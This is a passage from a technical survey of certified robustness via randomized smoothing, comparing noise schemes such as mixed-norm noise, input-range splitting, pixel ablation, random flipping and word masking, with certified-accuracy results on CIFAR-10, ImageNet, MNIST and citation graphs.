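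Yang and colleagues compared round, cubic and diamond-shaped noise against ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, again with a separate network for each. Round noise certified the most images, though they plot the results without giving the numbers. This agrees with their theory, in which the ideal noise shape is a Wulff crystal. For ℓ∞ changes, that crystal is a diamond with two features and a rhombic dodecahedron with three. With thousands of features, it is a polytope too complex to sample from easily, but a ball performs nearly as well, unlike a cube or a diamond.

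Only Zhang and colleagues reported a clear gain over the Gaussian. They multiplied the Gaussian density by ‖z‖∞^(−k), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the noise vector z. Among vectors of the same ℓ2 length, this factor is largest for those whose entries have similar absolute values. The noise cloud therefore extends further along the diagonals, where the attacker's worst changes lie, so the clouds around the original and changed inputs should overlap more. They proved that the worst change within radius r adds r to every feature, and estimated the certificate by sampling. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. As in their other experiments, they used existing networks and took the best one at each radius.

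| ℓ∞ radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58 | 42 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| Mixed-norm noise | 60 | 47 | 38 | 32 | 23 | 17 |

The mixed-norm noise certified 32% of the images at 8/255, about as many as Gaussian noise did at 6/255, so the radius grew by roughly a third. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got no non-trivial result with either kind of noise. At the smallest radius, better training helped more than changing the noise did, and the TRADES network of Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% with ordinary Gaussian noise.

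### Why a constant factor remains possible

A gain of a third does not contradict any of the three theorems, which concern how the radius changes as d grows. If some noise certified twice the Gaussian radius on images of every size, its radius would still shrink as 1/√d. Yang and colleagues leave the constant K unspecified, and the gap of 30 in Blum and colleagues' bound is more than large enough to allow a gain of a third. Kumar and colleagues' bound is much tighter, but it does not apply to the mixed-norm noise, whose features are not independent.

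But the size of this gain is hard to explain given the brightness classifier. Flipping the sign of any entry leaves the density of the mixed-norm noise unchanged, so the signs are random and independent even though the absolute values are not. The sum of thousands of such entries is again nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the ℓ2 length of the noise vector. This length hardly varies unless k is close to d, so for the same typical length and the same ρ, mixed-norm noise cannot certify a noticeably larger ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise.

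The gain would then have to come from a higher ρ, a better choice of noise strength, or chance. A higher ρ would be surprising, because Zhang and colleagues used networks trained on Gaussian noise. The mixed-norm noise did better in their toy problem with only five features, but with so few features the sum is not close to Gaussian, so this result does not apply to images.

### Certificates that use more information

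The theorems' premise does not apply to double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second kind of noise. Under double sampling's strong condition, the ℓ2 radius of 0.02σ√d converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not shrink as d grows.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the known limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. In one of their examples, a base classifier errs only in a narrow cone and is smoothed with uniform noise in a ball. An attack barely changes its votes, but a certificate that uses only ρ must treat all votes from the part of the shifted ball outside the original ball as errors. In high dimensions this part makes up nearly the whole ball, so the guaranteed vote share falls towards 0 while the true one stays near 1.

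Ettedgui and colleagues prove that votes under enough different noise distributions can be used to approximate the smoothed classifier's true robustness as closely as desired. In principle, one can divide the space around the image into small cells and measure the vote in each. As with double sampling, the smoothed classifier and its accuracy stay the same. But the number of noise distributions in the proof grows exponentially with d, so the general method is impossible for images. They also show that prior knowledge about the decision boundary can greatly reduce this number. Their analysis concerns ℓ2 attacks, though an ℓ2 radius that grows as √d would also give a constant ℓ∞ radius.

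To test whether better certificates are possible for real networks, they took three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise, and increased the radius of the noise by 0.05. If the certificate from ρ alone is the best possible for an image, the probability of the winning class has to fall as the noise gets wider. It rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This share may overstate how often a better certificate is possible, because the probabilities are estimated from samples. If such a small increase in noise hardly changes the true probabilities, about half of the estimates will rise by chance.

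## What is gained by splitting the input range instead of adding noise?

Splitting the input range gives the same ℓ1 guarantee as adding uniform noise, but a program can count all the votes instead of estimating them from a sample. Levine and Feizi introduced the method in 2021 and used it to certify 36.5% of CIFAR-10 test images against ℓ1 changes of size 4, compared with 27.1% for uniform noise. Certification also took about a thirtieth of the time. Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from two improvements that would also work with uniform noise.

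### Cutting the range of a pixel value

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each value, the scheme draws a random cut uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. When λ is at least ½, a cut below 1 divides the range into two intervals, and the scheme replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the interval that contains it. A cut above 1 falls outside the range, so the value becomes ½, the midpoint of the whole range. For example, with λ = 1 and a pixel value of 0.3, a cut at 0.5 gives 0.25, a cut at 0.2 gives 0.6, and a cut at 1.4 gives 0.5.

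The base classifier therefore gets information only about whether the pixel value is above or below a random threshold, and often it gets no information about the value. If λ is below ½, the scheme places thresholds at intervals of 2λ across the range, which gives the base classifier more precise information.

The proof is shorter than any proof for additive noise. Suppose an attacker changes the i-th pixel value by δᵢ. The base classifier receives the same midpoint unless the cut falls between the old and the new value, which happens with probability at most |δᵢ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one pixel value is at most the sum of these bounds, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). If it happens for none, the altered copy is identical to the original one and gets the same vote.

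No class can therefore gain or lose more than a share ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the votes. Let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the two leading classes. In the worst case the leader loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the answer cannot change within an ℓ1 radius of

R = λ(p_A − p_B).

If the two classes have all the votes between them, this equals λ(2ρ − 1), the formula for uniform noise.

### One random number for the whole image

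Each cut has to be uniformly distributed on its own, but the cuts for different pixel values can depend on each other in any way, because the union bound doesn't require independence. So Levine and Feizi derive all the cuts from a single number. Before training, they choose a fixed pseudorandom offset for each pixel value and store the offsets with the classifier. To make a copy, they draw one base cut, add each pixel value's offset to it, and subtract 2λ wherever the sum exceeds 2λ.

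In a digital image, every pixel value is a multiple of 1/q, where q is 255 for ordinary files. The cuts therefore only need to fall halfway between neighbouring grey levels, which leaves 2λq possible base cuts. The program runs the base classifier once for each and counts the votes. With independent cuts, an exact count would take (2λq)^d runs for d features.

The table shows a small case with two pixel values and offsets of 0 and 1/2. Here q = 4 and 2λ = 5/4, so there are five copies.

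| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut for the first pixel | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 9/8 |
| First pixel (true value 1/4) becomes | 9/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 7/16 | 1/2 |
| Cut for the second pixel | 5/8 | 7/8 | 9/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Second pixel (true value 3/4) becomes | 13/16 | 7/16 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 11/16 |

If an attacker raises the first pixel from 1/4 to 1/2, only copy 2 changes, because 3/8 is the only cut between the two values. That is one copy in five, which matches the formula |δᵢ|/(2λ). If the attacker also lowers the second pixel from 3/4 to 1/2, copy 1 changes too, making two copies in five.

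With independent cuts, both changes would sometimes affect the same copy, so only 36% of the copies would differ instead of 40%. Fixed offsets give up this small advantage. It is one way to exploit the limited range of pixel values, which *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses to derive larger certificates.

The exact count takes 2λq runs of the base classifier, where λ = σ√3. That is about 440 runs at σ = 0.5 and about 3,100 at σ = 3.5 (λ ≈ 6.06), the highest noise level in the experiments. The usual estimate for uniform noise takes 100,000 runs.

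The offsets have to differ between pixels because a cut misses the range from 0 to 1 most of the time when λ is large. At σ = 3.5, it misses in 92% of the copies. If all pixels had the same cut, 92% of the copies would be uniformly grey, and their votes would be the same for every image. With different offsets, each copy of a CIFAR-10 image contains information about roughly 250 of the 3,072 pixel values, and these differ from copy to copy. The choice of offsets hardly mattered when Levine and Feizi repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with three random seeds, as the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the offsets, since the proof works for any fixed choice.

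The exact count removes the failure probability α. *LipNeXt* (2026), which also avoids random sampling but uses a different method, argues that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes randomized smoothing unsuitable for security-critical applications. But the exact guarantee covers only altered images whose values are also multiples of 1/255. This restriction is mild because an attacker who saves the altered image in a standard file has to round its values anyway.

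### Why the same shortcut fails for uniform noise

Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels and λ = ½. The scheme adds the same random number, uniform between −½ and ½, to both pixels. The noise in each pixel is still uniform, but it cancels in the difference between the two pixels. The base classifier returns class A whenever the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4.

For the image (0.8, 0.2) the difference is 0.6, so every noisy copy is classified as A, and the formula for uniform noise would certify a radius of 0.5. That certificate would be false, because the image (0.6, 0.4) is at an ℓ1 distance of only 0.4 and none of its noisy copies is classified as A.

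Splitting with the same cut for both pixels avoids this problem. The change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) affects only the copies with a cut between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. These are 40% of the copies, which equals the union bound.

Splitting leaves most of the randomized copies of an image unchanged when the image changes, no matter how the cuts for different pixels depend on each other. Additive noise carries every change to the image into every copy, so its guarantee depends on the overlap between the copies of the original image and those of the changed one. If a single random number sets the noise for every pixel, each set of copies lies on a line, and the two lines may not meet.

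### The measured comparison

Levine and Feizi trained and tested their networks the way Yang and colleagues had for uniform noise, with the same 15 noise levels from σ = 0.15 to 3.5. They also reran the uniform noise experiments for comparison. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, using the best noise level at each radius.

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
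| Uniform | 70.5 | 58.4 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Uniform, stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Splitting | 72.3 | 63.1 | 56.2 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Splitting, stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

With the better training method for each scheme, splitting leads uniform noise by 1 point at radius 0.5 and by 9 points at radius 4.0. With ordinary training, the lead at radius 4.0 is more than 16 points. Stability training helps uniform noise at every radius but lowers the accuracy of splitting noise at small radii. Levine and Feizi do not explain why. At the lowest noise level, σ = 0.15, the schemes barely differ, and uniform noise is slightly ahead with stability training.

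At σ = 3.5, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds with splitting and 13.44 seconds with uniform noise on the same graphics card. This factor of 33 is about what we would expect from the number of runs. On ImageNet, splitting did better at all three noise levels Levine and Feizi tested, though they plot these results without giving the numbers.

### Where the gain comes from

Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent cuts, which they certified from 100,000 random samples, as they did for uniform noise. At intermediate noise levels, this version did about as well as uniform noise, and splitting with the exact count did better than both. At high noise levels, the largest gap was between uniform noise and splitting with independent cuts. The exact count therefore seems to explain most of the gain at intermediate levels, while the different form of the noise seems to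 explain most of it at high levels.

Counting the votes exactly removes the sampling error. It also gives the vote share of every class, so the winning class can be certified without more than half the votes.

Sampling error can explain only a small part of the gain. With ordinary training, the best level for uniform noise at a radius of 1.5 is σ = 1.75, where an image needs a ρ of about 0.75 to be certified. With 100,000 samples, the lower confidence bound is about 0.004 below the measured share, which reduces the radius by 0.026. Judging by how fast this network's accuracy falls as the radius grows, that reduction lowers certified accuracy by about 0.4 points, while splitting leads by 5.5 points.

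The vote share of the runner-up probably matters more. With λ = 6.06, vote shares of 45% for the winner and 15% for the runner-up certify a radius of 1.8, whereas Yang and colleagues' procedure, which estimates only the winner's share, ρ, certifies nothing. But Levine and Feizi prove the same formula for uniform noise. One could estimate an upper bound on each rival's share from the same 100,000 samples with little loss of precision, so uniform noise could get much of this gain without splitting. The fixed offsets may also help, since the network is trained and used on the same few thousand patterns of cuts.

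The remaining gain comes from how each scheme represents the noisy values that contain no information about the image. Splitting noise sets them all to ½, which a network can easily learn to ignore. At σ = 3.5, uniform noise spreads them from −5.06 to 6.06, and the informative values lie in two narrow bands just outside that range. At this noise level and with ordinary training, the network using splitting noise classified 65% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 53% for the network using uniform noise.

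A simple function converts uniform noise into splitting noise. It sets every noisy value between 1 − λ and λ to ½, and shifts and rescales the others. Levine and Feizi therefore tested whether a network that removes noise from images could learn to make up for the difference. They placed such a denoising layer in front of the classifier and trained it in three ways on CIFAR-10:

- to make a classifier trained on clean images give the same output for the denoised image as for the original;
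- to reproduce the original pixel values, again with a classifier trained on clean images;
- to reproduce the original pixel values, followed by joint training of the denoiser and a new classifier on noisy images.

With all three methods, splitting with independent cuts still did better than uniform noise at σ = 2.0 and above. In one case uniform noise seemed to do better at large radii, but that classifier was right on only about 10% of the clean images, no more than if it always returned the same class. Levine and Feizi suggest that uniform noise may also be hard for the denoiser to learn.

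The network does not have to learn the conversion, though. If a program applies the function to each noisy value before passing the image to the network, the result is exactly splitting noise with independent cuts. The function then counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate for uniform noise remains valid and this gain, too, is available with uniform noise. Only the certainty and speed of the exact count require splitting.

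The certified radius may also be smaller than necessary, even though Levine and Feizi prove that some base classifier reaches the maximum rate at which the vote shares can change, however the cuts depend on each other. For example, if all pixels have the same cut and λ is above 1, the votes on the grey copies never change. With two classes and λ = 6.06, an image whose top class has more than 58% of the votes is then safe against any attack, but the formula still gives it a finite radius.

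### Charging more for small changes

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends splitting to threat models between ℓ1 and ℓ0. For an exponent p between 0 and 1, the ℓp size of a perturbation δ is the sum of |δᵢ|^p over all features, raised to the power 1/p. With p = ½, changing a pixel value by 1 adds 1 to the sum, changing it by 0.25 adds 0.5, and changing it by 0.01 adds 0.1. Under ℓ1 the last two changes would add 0.25 and 0.01, and under ℓ0 every change adds 1.

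The proof now requires that a cut separates the old and new values with probability at most |δᵢ|^p/α, where α sets the noise level. With a fixed distance Λ between cuts (2λ in the earlier notation), this probability is |δᵢ|/Λ until |δᵢ| reaches Λ, and 1 beyond that. Mixing several values of Λ produces a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. Levine and Feizi prove that such mixtures can produce any smooth, increasing, concave function g with g(0) = 0 and g(1) at most 1. In the required mixture, Λ has density −z·g″(z) at each z below 1 and equals 1 with probability g′(1), and there is no cut with probability 1 − g(1).

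For p = ½ and α = 1, Λ is 1 half of the time and otherwise has the density 1/(2√z) between 0 and 1. For a change of 0.25, the width is at most 0.25 with probability 0.25, and a cut then always separates the two values. Larger widths add another 0.25 to the probability of separation, so the total is 0.5, which matches the square root of 0.25. If p_A and p_B are again the two leading vote shares, the answer cannot change as long as the sum of |δᵢ|^p is below α(p_A − p_B)/2.

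When Λ varies, the midpoint no longer determines the interval, so the base classifier receives two images, one with the lower ends of the intervals and one with the upper ends.

An exact count is also harder, because the combinations of width and cut are not equally likely. Using the same Λ for all pixels and weighting the results performed poorly. This approach averages several ℓ1 certificates, and for α above 1 it leaves the whole image blank in a share 1 − 1/α of the votes. Levine and Feizi instead use an integer program to find a distribution in which every probability is a multiple of 1/1000. The distribution's curve never exceeds the target, which preserves the guarantee, and is at most 0.02 below it. They list the outcomes, repeat each one in proportion to its probability, and go through the list from a different starting point for each pixel value. For larger α they add outcomes without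 a cut, so the count takes 1000α runs, at most 18,000 in the main experiments.

A natural baseline converts the ℓ1 certificates from 2021 to ℓp certificates. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so an ℓ1 radius R above 1 also guarantees an ℓp radius of at least R^(1/p). The table compares the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| ℓ½ radius | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
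| Converted ℓ1 certificate | 42.7 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| Variable cut distance | 56.7 | 49.8 | 42.3 | 34.4 | 16.3 |

A radius of 40 covers, for example, changing six pixel values by any amount or 25 values by 1/16 each. The results for p = ⅓ were similar. On ImageNet, one network certified many images at an ℓ½ radius close to 80 and classified more than half of the clean images correctly. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that attacks of this kind have not yet appeared in practice. As p approaches 0, each pixel value is either fully visible or fully hidden, and the scheme becomes a derandomized form of ablation.

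### Attempts at ℓ2 and later work

Splitting does not carry over to ℓ2 changes in the same way, because the squared ℓ2 size adds up δᵢ², which is not concave. Suppose a cut separated any two values with probability at most the square of their distance. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 steps of 0.01, a cut would fall within each step with probability at most 0.0001, and so within the whole range with probability at most 0.01. With finer steps this bound approaches 0, so the cut would never separate black from white, and the base classifier would get no information about the image.

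Converting the ℓ1 certificate to an ℓ2 one doesn't help much either, because an ℓ1 radius R guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only R/√d. On CIFAR-10, even a unanimous vote at λ = 6.06 certifies an ℓ2 radius of just 0.11. In 2022, Levine and Feizi described deterministic ℓ2 certification on ImageNet as an open problem.

Splitting noise itself seems to have developed little since then. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) gives ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates, but only for ensembles of decision stumps, classifiers that each compare a single feature with thresholds. Such an ensemble reached 82.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 5.0 when distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s.

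*SPLITZ* (2024) splits the network instead of the range of pixel values. It limits how fast the output of the first half can change and smooths the second half with random Gaussian noise. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 was 43.2%, compared with 22.0% for the original Gaussian smoothing. *LipNeXt* uses no smoothing. It limits how fast the output of the whole network can change, which gives deterministic guarantees for networks with up to billions of parameters.

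For ℓ1 changes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for uniform noise. Levine and Feizi's splitting noise certified 42.7% at that radius. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image and approximates the distribution of its class probabilities. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but a real network is only approximately linear, so the radius could be too large unless the error has a proven limit. The exact count for splitting noise needs no such approximation.

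## How does hiding or flipping features certify changes to a few of them?

Hiding most of an image at random protects well against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, because most of the masked copies show none of the altered pixels. Gaussian noise works poorly against this attacker. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on ImageNet with an attacker who could change five pixels. Hiding pixels certified 58.6% of the test images, while Gaussian smoothing certified none.

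### Why a few pixels exhaust the Gaussian radius

Turning m pixel values from black to white is a change of ℓ2 size √m. A colour pixel has three values, so a change to five colour pixels can be as large as √15, or about 3.87. To certify a change of that size with 100,000 votes, Gaussian noise needs a σ larger than the whole range of a pixel value, which is 1. Jia and colleagues tried no σ above 1, which explains the zero in the comparison.

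Limiting an attacker to five pixels rules out most changes of this ℓ2 size, but it does not increase the certified radius. Whether a change affects a few pixels or all of them, the worst-case base classifier can have a flat boundary at right angles to it.

### Replacing values at random

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses noise designed for features that take a limited number of values. Each feature keeps its value with probability κ and otherwise changes to one of the other values, all equally likely. A binary feature, such as a black or white pixel, therefore flips with probability 1 − κ.

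To find the worst base classifier, the proof again sorts the noisy copies by their likelihood ratio. Suppose κ is 0.8 and an attacker changes two binary features. The other features have the same distribution before and after the change, so only these two affect the ratio.

| Changed features that show the new value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the change | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
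| Probability after the change | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Ratio | 1/16 | 1 | 16 |

The worst losing region is filled first with copies from the last column. If its probability is only 0.031 before the change, it can reach ½ afterwards, so ρ has to be above 0.969. For a change to one feature, ρ has to be above 0.875.

Adding Gaussian noise to binary features and rounding each result to 0 or 1 produces flipping noise, with a fixed probability of flipping each feature. A σ of 0.594 gives κ = 0.8. The Gaussian formula is also valid for this rounded noise, but it requires a ρ of 0.954 for one change and 0.991 for two. These requirements also cover base classifiers that use the exact noisy values, which a classifier given only the rounded values cannot do.

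When each feature has more than two possible values, Lee and colleagues group the copies by u, the number of features in which a copy differs from the original input, and v, the number in which it differs from the altered one. If β is the probability of each replacement value, a copy has probability κ^(d−u)β^u before the change and κ^(d−v)β^v after it. The ratio of these two probabilities is therefore the same for every copy in a group. The program counts the copies in each group and goes through the groups in order of their ratio until it finds the smallest ρ that guarantees the answer.

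There can be up to (d + 1)² groups, and the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the program uses very large integers. For ImageNet-sized images, the calculation took about four days for each combination of κ and radius. But the result depends only on κ, the radius and the image format, so it can be reused for every image of that format and every network.

### Flipping noise and Gaussian noise compared

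Lee and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST images reduced to black and white. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The middle row gives the results of applying the Gaussian formula to the network in the first row, with the flips treated as rounded Gaussian noise.

| Changed pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping noise | 92.1 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 20.2 |
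| Flipping noise, Gaussian formula | 83.0 | 55.7 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.4 | 70.1 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 7.8 | 0 |

On these images, the advantage of flipping noise comes from its proof. The network trained on flips does worse than the one trained on Gaussian noise when both use the Gaussian formula.

Lee and colleagues could also try every possible attack that changes one or two pixels. The smoothed classifier withstood all one-pixel attacks on 95.4% of the images and all two-pixel attacks on 92.6%. The certified share of images is close to this for one pixel but 15 percentage points lower for two. When they instead smoothed decision trees, whose structure allows an exact calculation, the guaranteed probability of the right class was 0.36 higher for one change and 0.40 higher for two.

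On ImageNet, with each of a pixel's three colour values counted as a separate feature, random replacement certified 53.8% of the images against a change to one feature, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. The lead was smaller for changes to seven features, with 17.6% certified compared with 13.8%.

### Hiding pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed a simpler scheme. Each copy keeps k of the d pixels, chosen at random, and marks all the others as missing. Suppose an attacker has altered m pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels from d, all equally likely, and C(d − m, k) of them avoid the altered pixels. The chance that a copy shows at least one altered pixel is therefore

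Δ = 1 − C(d − m, k)/C(d, k).

A copy that shows none of them is identical to the copy of the original image with the same pixels, so the base classifier gives the same vote. No class can gain or lose more than a share Δ of the votes, and the answer cannot change as long as

ρ − Δ > ½.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how much the attacker changes each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If k is 45, a copy shows any given pixel with a probability of about 6%, and the probability Δ that it shows at least one of eight altered pixels is about 0.38. Certifying an image against eight altered pixels therefore requires a ρ above 0.88. For twelve altered pixels, Δ is above ½, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than eleven.

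Showing the base classifier more pixels makes it more accurate but lowers this ceiling. The table gives results on MNIST. The median radius is the largest number of altered pixels at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Pixels shown (k) | 10 | 20 | 45 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, % | 74.9 | 90.3 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Median radius | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Ceiling for a unanimous vote | 52 | 26 | 11 | 5 |

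The network must be able to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore encode each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no grey value produces. Filling the hidden pixels with the average grey worked almost as well, with a median radius of 7 instead of 8. Few MNIST pixels have exactly this grey value, so the network can still identify the hidden ones.

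Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with a program that searches for small sets of pixels to change. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The classifier's actual robustness may therefore be well above the certified 8 pixels, although a stronger attack might need fewer than 31.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier with k = 75 correctly classified 78.3% of the unaltered images and had a median radius of 7 pixels. The ImageNet classifier was given 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, about 2%, and correctly classified 61% of the images, with a median radius of 16. This median depends heavily on the errors because they count as failures at every radius. Among the correctly classified images, the median was 33 pixels, just below the upper limit of 34 for this k. At least half of these images must therefore have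 had a ρ above 0.98. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) criticizes the median radius for capturing only a small part of the certified accuracy curve.

### Ablation against noise

The comparison by Jia and colleagues covers more radii. They certified 500 test images per dataset, with 100,000 votes per image. For the Gaussian and for random replacement, they took the best noise level at each radius. For ablation they used one fixed k per dataset, which if anything puts it at a disadvantage. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

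| Altered colour pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 11.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, random replacement | 18.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ablation | 70.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, random replacement | 33.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, ablation | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 |

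Ablation's lead over random replacement comes partly from how each scheme treats colour. Ablation hides whole pixels, while Lee and colleagues randomize a pixel's three colour values separately, so one altered pixel counts as three changes. This makes it hard to interpret the median radii that Levine and Feizi compare on ImageNet, 16 for ablation and 1 for random replacement. But ablation also had the larger median radius on MNIST, which has no colour, with 8 pixels compared with 4.

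For a single change, the two proofs hardly differ. On ImageNet, random replacement with κ = 0.1 requires a ρ of 0.596 to certify a change to one colour value. At the same ρ, ablation could show 9.6% of the values, slightly less than random replacement keeps. But an ablated copy gives the base classifier more information, because random replacement doesn't show which values are original. Levine and Feizi calculated that an ablated copy contains about 116,000 bits of information about the image and a copy with random replacements about 51,000, assuming that all possible images are equally likely. Real images are more regular, which may help a network detect some of the replaced values, but ablation makes that task unnecessary.

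*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) described ablation as the state of the art among certified defences against ℓ0 changes. But showing scattered pixels works poorly against an attacker who can fill a contiguous patch. On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 pixel patch gives a Δ of about 0.72 even if copies show only 50 pixels. Schemes that show one small contiguous region do better.

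### A tight proof and better estimates

Jia and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares under ablation. A copy that shows an altered pixel could not have come from the original image, so the votes on copies of the original don't constrain how the base classifier labels it. For some base classifier, the attack therefore moves every vote the winning class can lose to the runner-up. The general condition for a guarantee is that the winner's lead over the runner-up exceeds 2Δ.

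Jia and colleagues also slightly enlarged the radius by rounding up the lower bound on the vote share. There are finitely many ways to choose the visible pixels, so the true share is a multiple of 1/C(d, k), and the bound can be raised to the next multiple. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, these multiples are about 10⁻⁸⁵ apart, and Jia and colleagues found negligible differences in certified accuracy.

Estimating the runner-up's share helped more; Levine and Feizi had used only the winner's in their experiments. Computing confidence intervals for all classes at once raised certified accuracy against five altered pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

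Jia and colleagues extended the guarantee to classifiers that return several likely classes, as search engines and recommendation systems do. To push the correct class out of the top three, an attacker has to raise three rivals above it, and so must split the affected votes among them. On ImageNet, the correct class provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images with five altered pixels, compared with 9.0% for Gaussian noise.

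### Sparse data and graphs

Flipping every feature with the same probability destroys data that consist mostly of zeros. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. The links can be stored as a table with a 1 for each linked pair of papers and a 0 for every other pair. Flipping 1% of the entries adds about 79,000 random links, or 28 per paper, while the average paper starts with 6.

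The scheme uses two probabilities, p₋ for turning a 1 into a 0 and p₊ for turning a 0 into a 1. A large p₋ and a small p₊ give strong noise without filling the table with false links. The certificate has one radius for attacks that delete 1s and another for attacks that add them.

Suppose p₋ is 0.6 and p₊ is 0.01. If an attacker deletes a single 1, the probability that a copy shows a 0 in its place rises from 0.6 to 0.99. This increases the probability of the worst losing region by a factor of at most 1.65, so a ρ above 0.70 is enough. If the attacker instead adds a 1, the probability that a copy shows a 1 there rises from 0.01 to 0.4, and ρ has to be above 0.82. If the scheme flips both ones and zeros with probability 0.1, either change requires a ρ above 0.94.

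Bojchevski and colleagues also made the calculation much faster. Features that the attacker leaves alone do not affect the likelihood ratio, so if the attacker changes r binary features, the calculation needs only r + 1 groups of copies, however many features there are. For flipping noise with a single probability, this gives the same radius as the method of Lee and colleagues, which needs (d + 1)² groups, too many to compute for a table with millions of entries.

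The experiments tested the scheme on a graph neural network, which classifies each paper by its own words and those of the papers linked to it. The attacker could add or delete words. The table gives the average certified radius.

| Scheme | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, 20% of entries shown | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
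| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |

A loss of accuracy may not show in the average radii, but Bojchevski and colleagues report that accuracy on unaltered data differed by at most 2% between the flip probabilities they plotted for this task. For the first two rows, they chose the strongest noise that kept accuracy reasonable.

Robustness to attacks on the links was harder to certify, especially when links were added, because most papers have so few links that a handful of false ones can outweigh the real ones. None of the three graph networks tested was really robust against such attacks. A certificate against deletions can still be useful when someone may already have added false links, because the clean graph gets the same answer as the current one if it can be recovered by deleting no more links than the certificate covers.

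### Words and bytes

Masking words works like hiding pixels. *CR-UTP* (2024) describes a scheme by Zeng and colleagues that shows the language model k of a sentence's h words and replaces the others with a mask symbol. For one altered word, Δ is k/h, so the scheme has to hide more than half of the sentence to certify anything. Because sentences are short, this leaves the model few words to work with. With 5 of 20 words visible, two altered words give a Δ of 0.45, so the model has to classify more than 95% of the masked copies correctly while seeing only a quarter of the words. *CR-UTP* tries to improve accuracy under heavy masking without retraining the language model. *CluCERT* (2025) instead replaces the masked words with words of similar meaning, so the model gets a complete sentence.

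Masking assumes that every word keeps its position. If an attacker inserts a word at the beginning, all the others move, and masked copies of the original and the altered text no longer match. *RS-Del* (2023) therefore deletes random elements of a sequence and closes the gaps. It certifies robustness to changes measured by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

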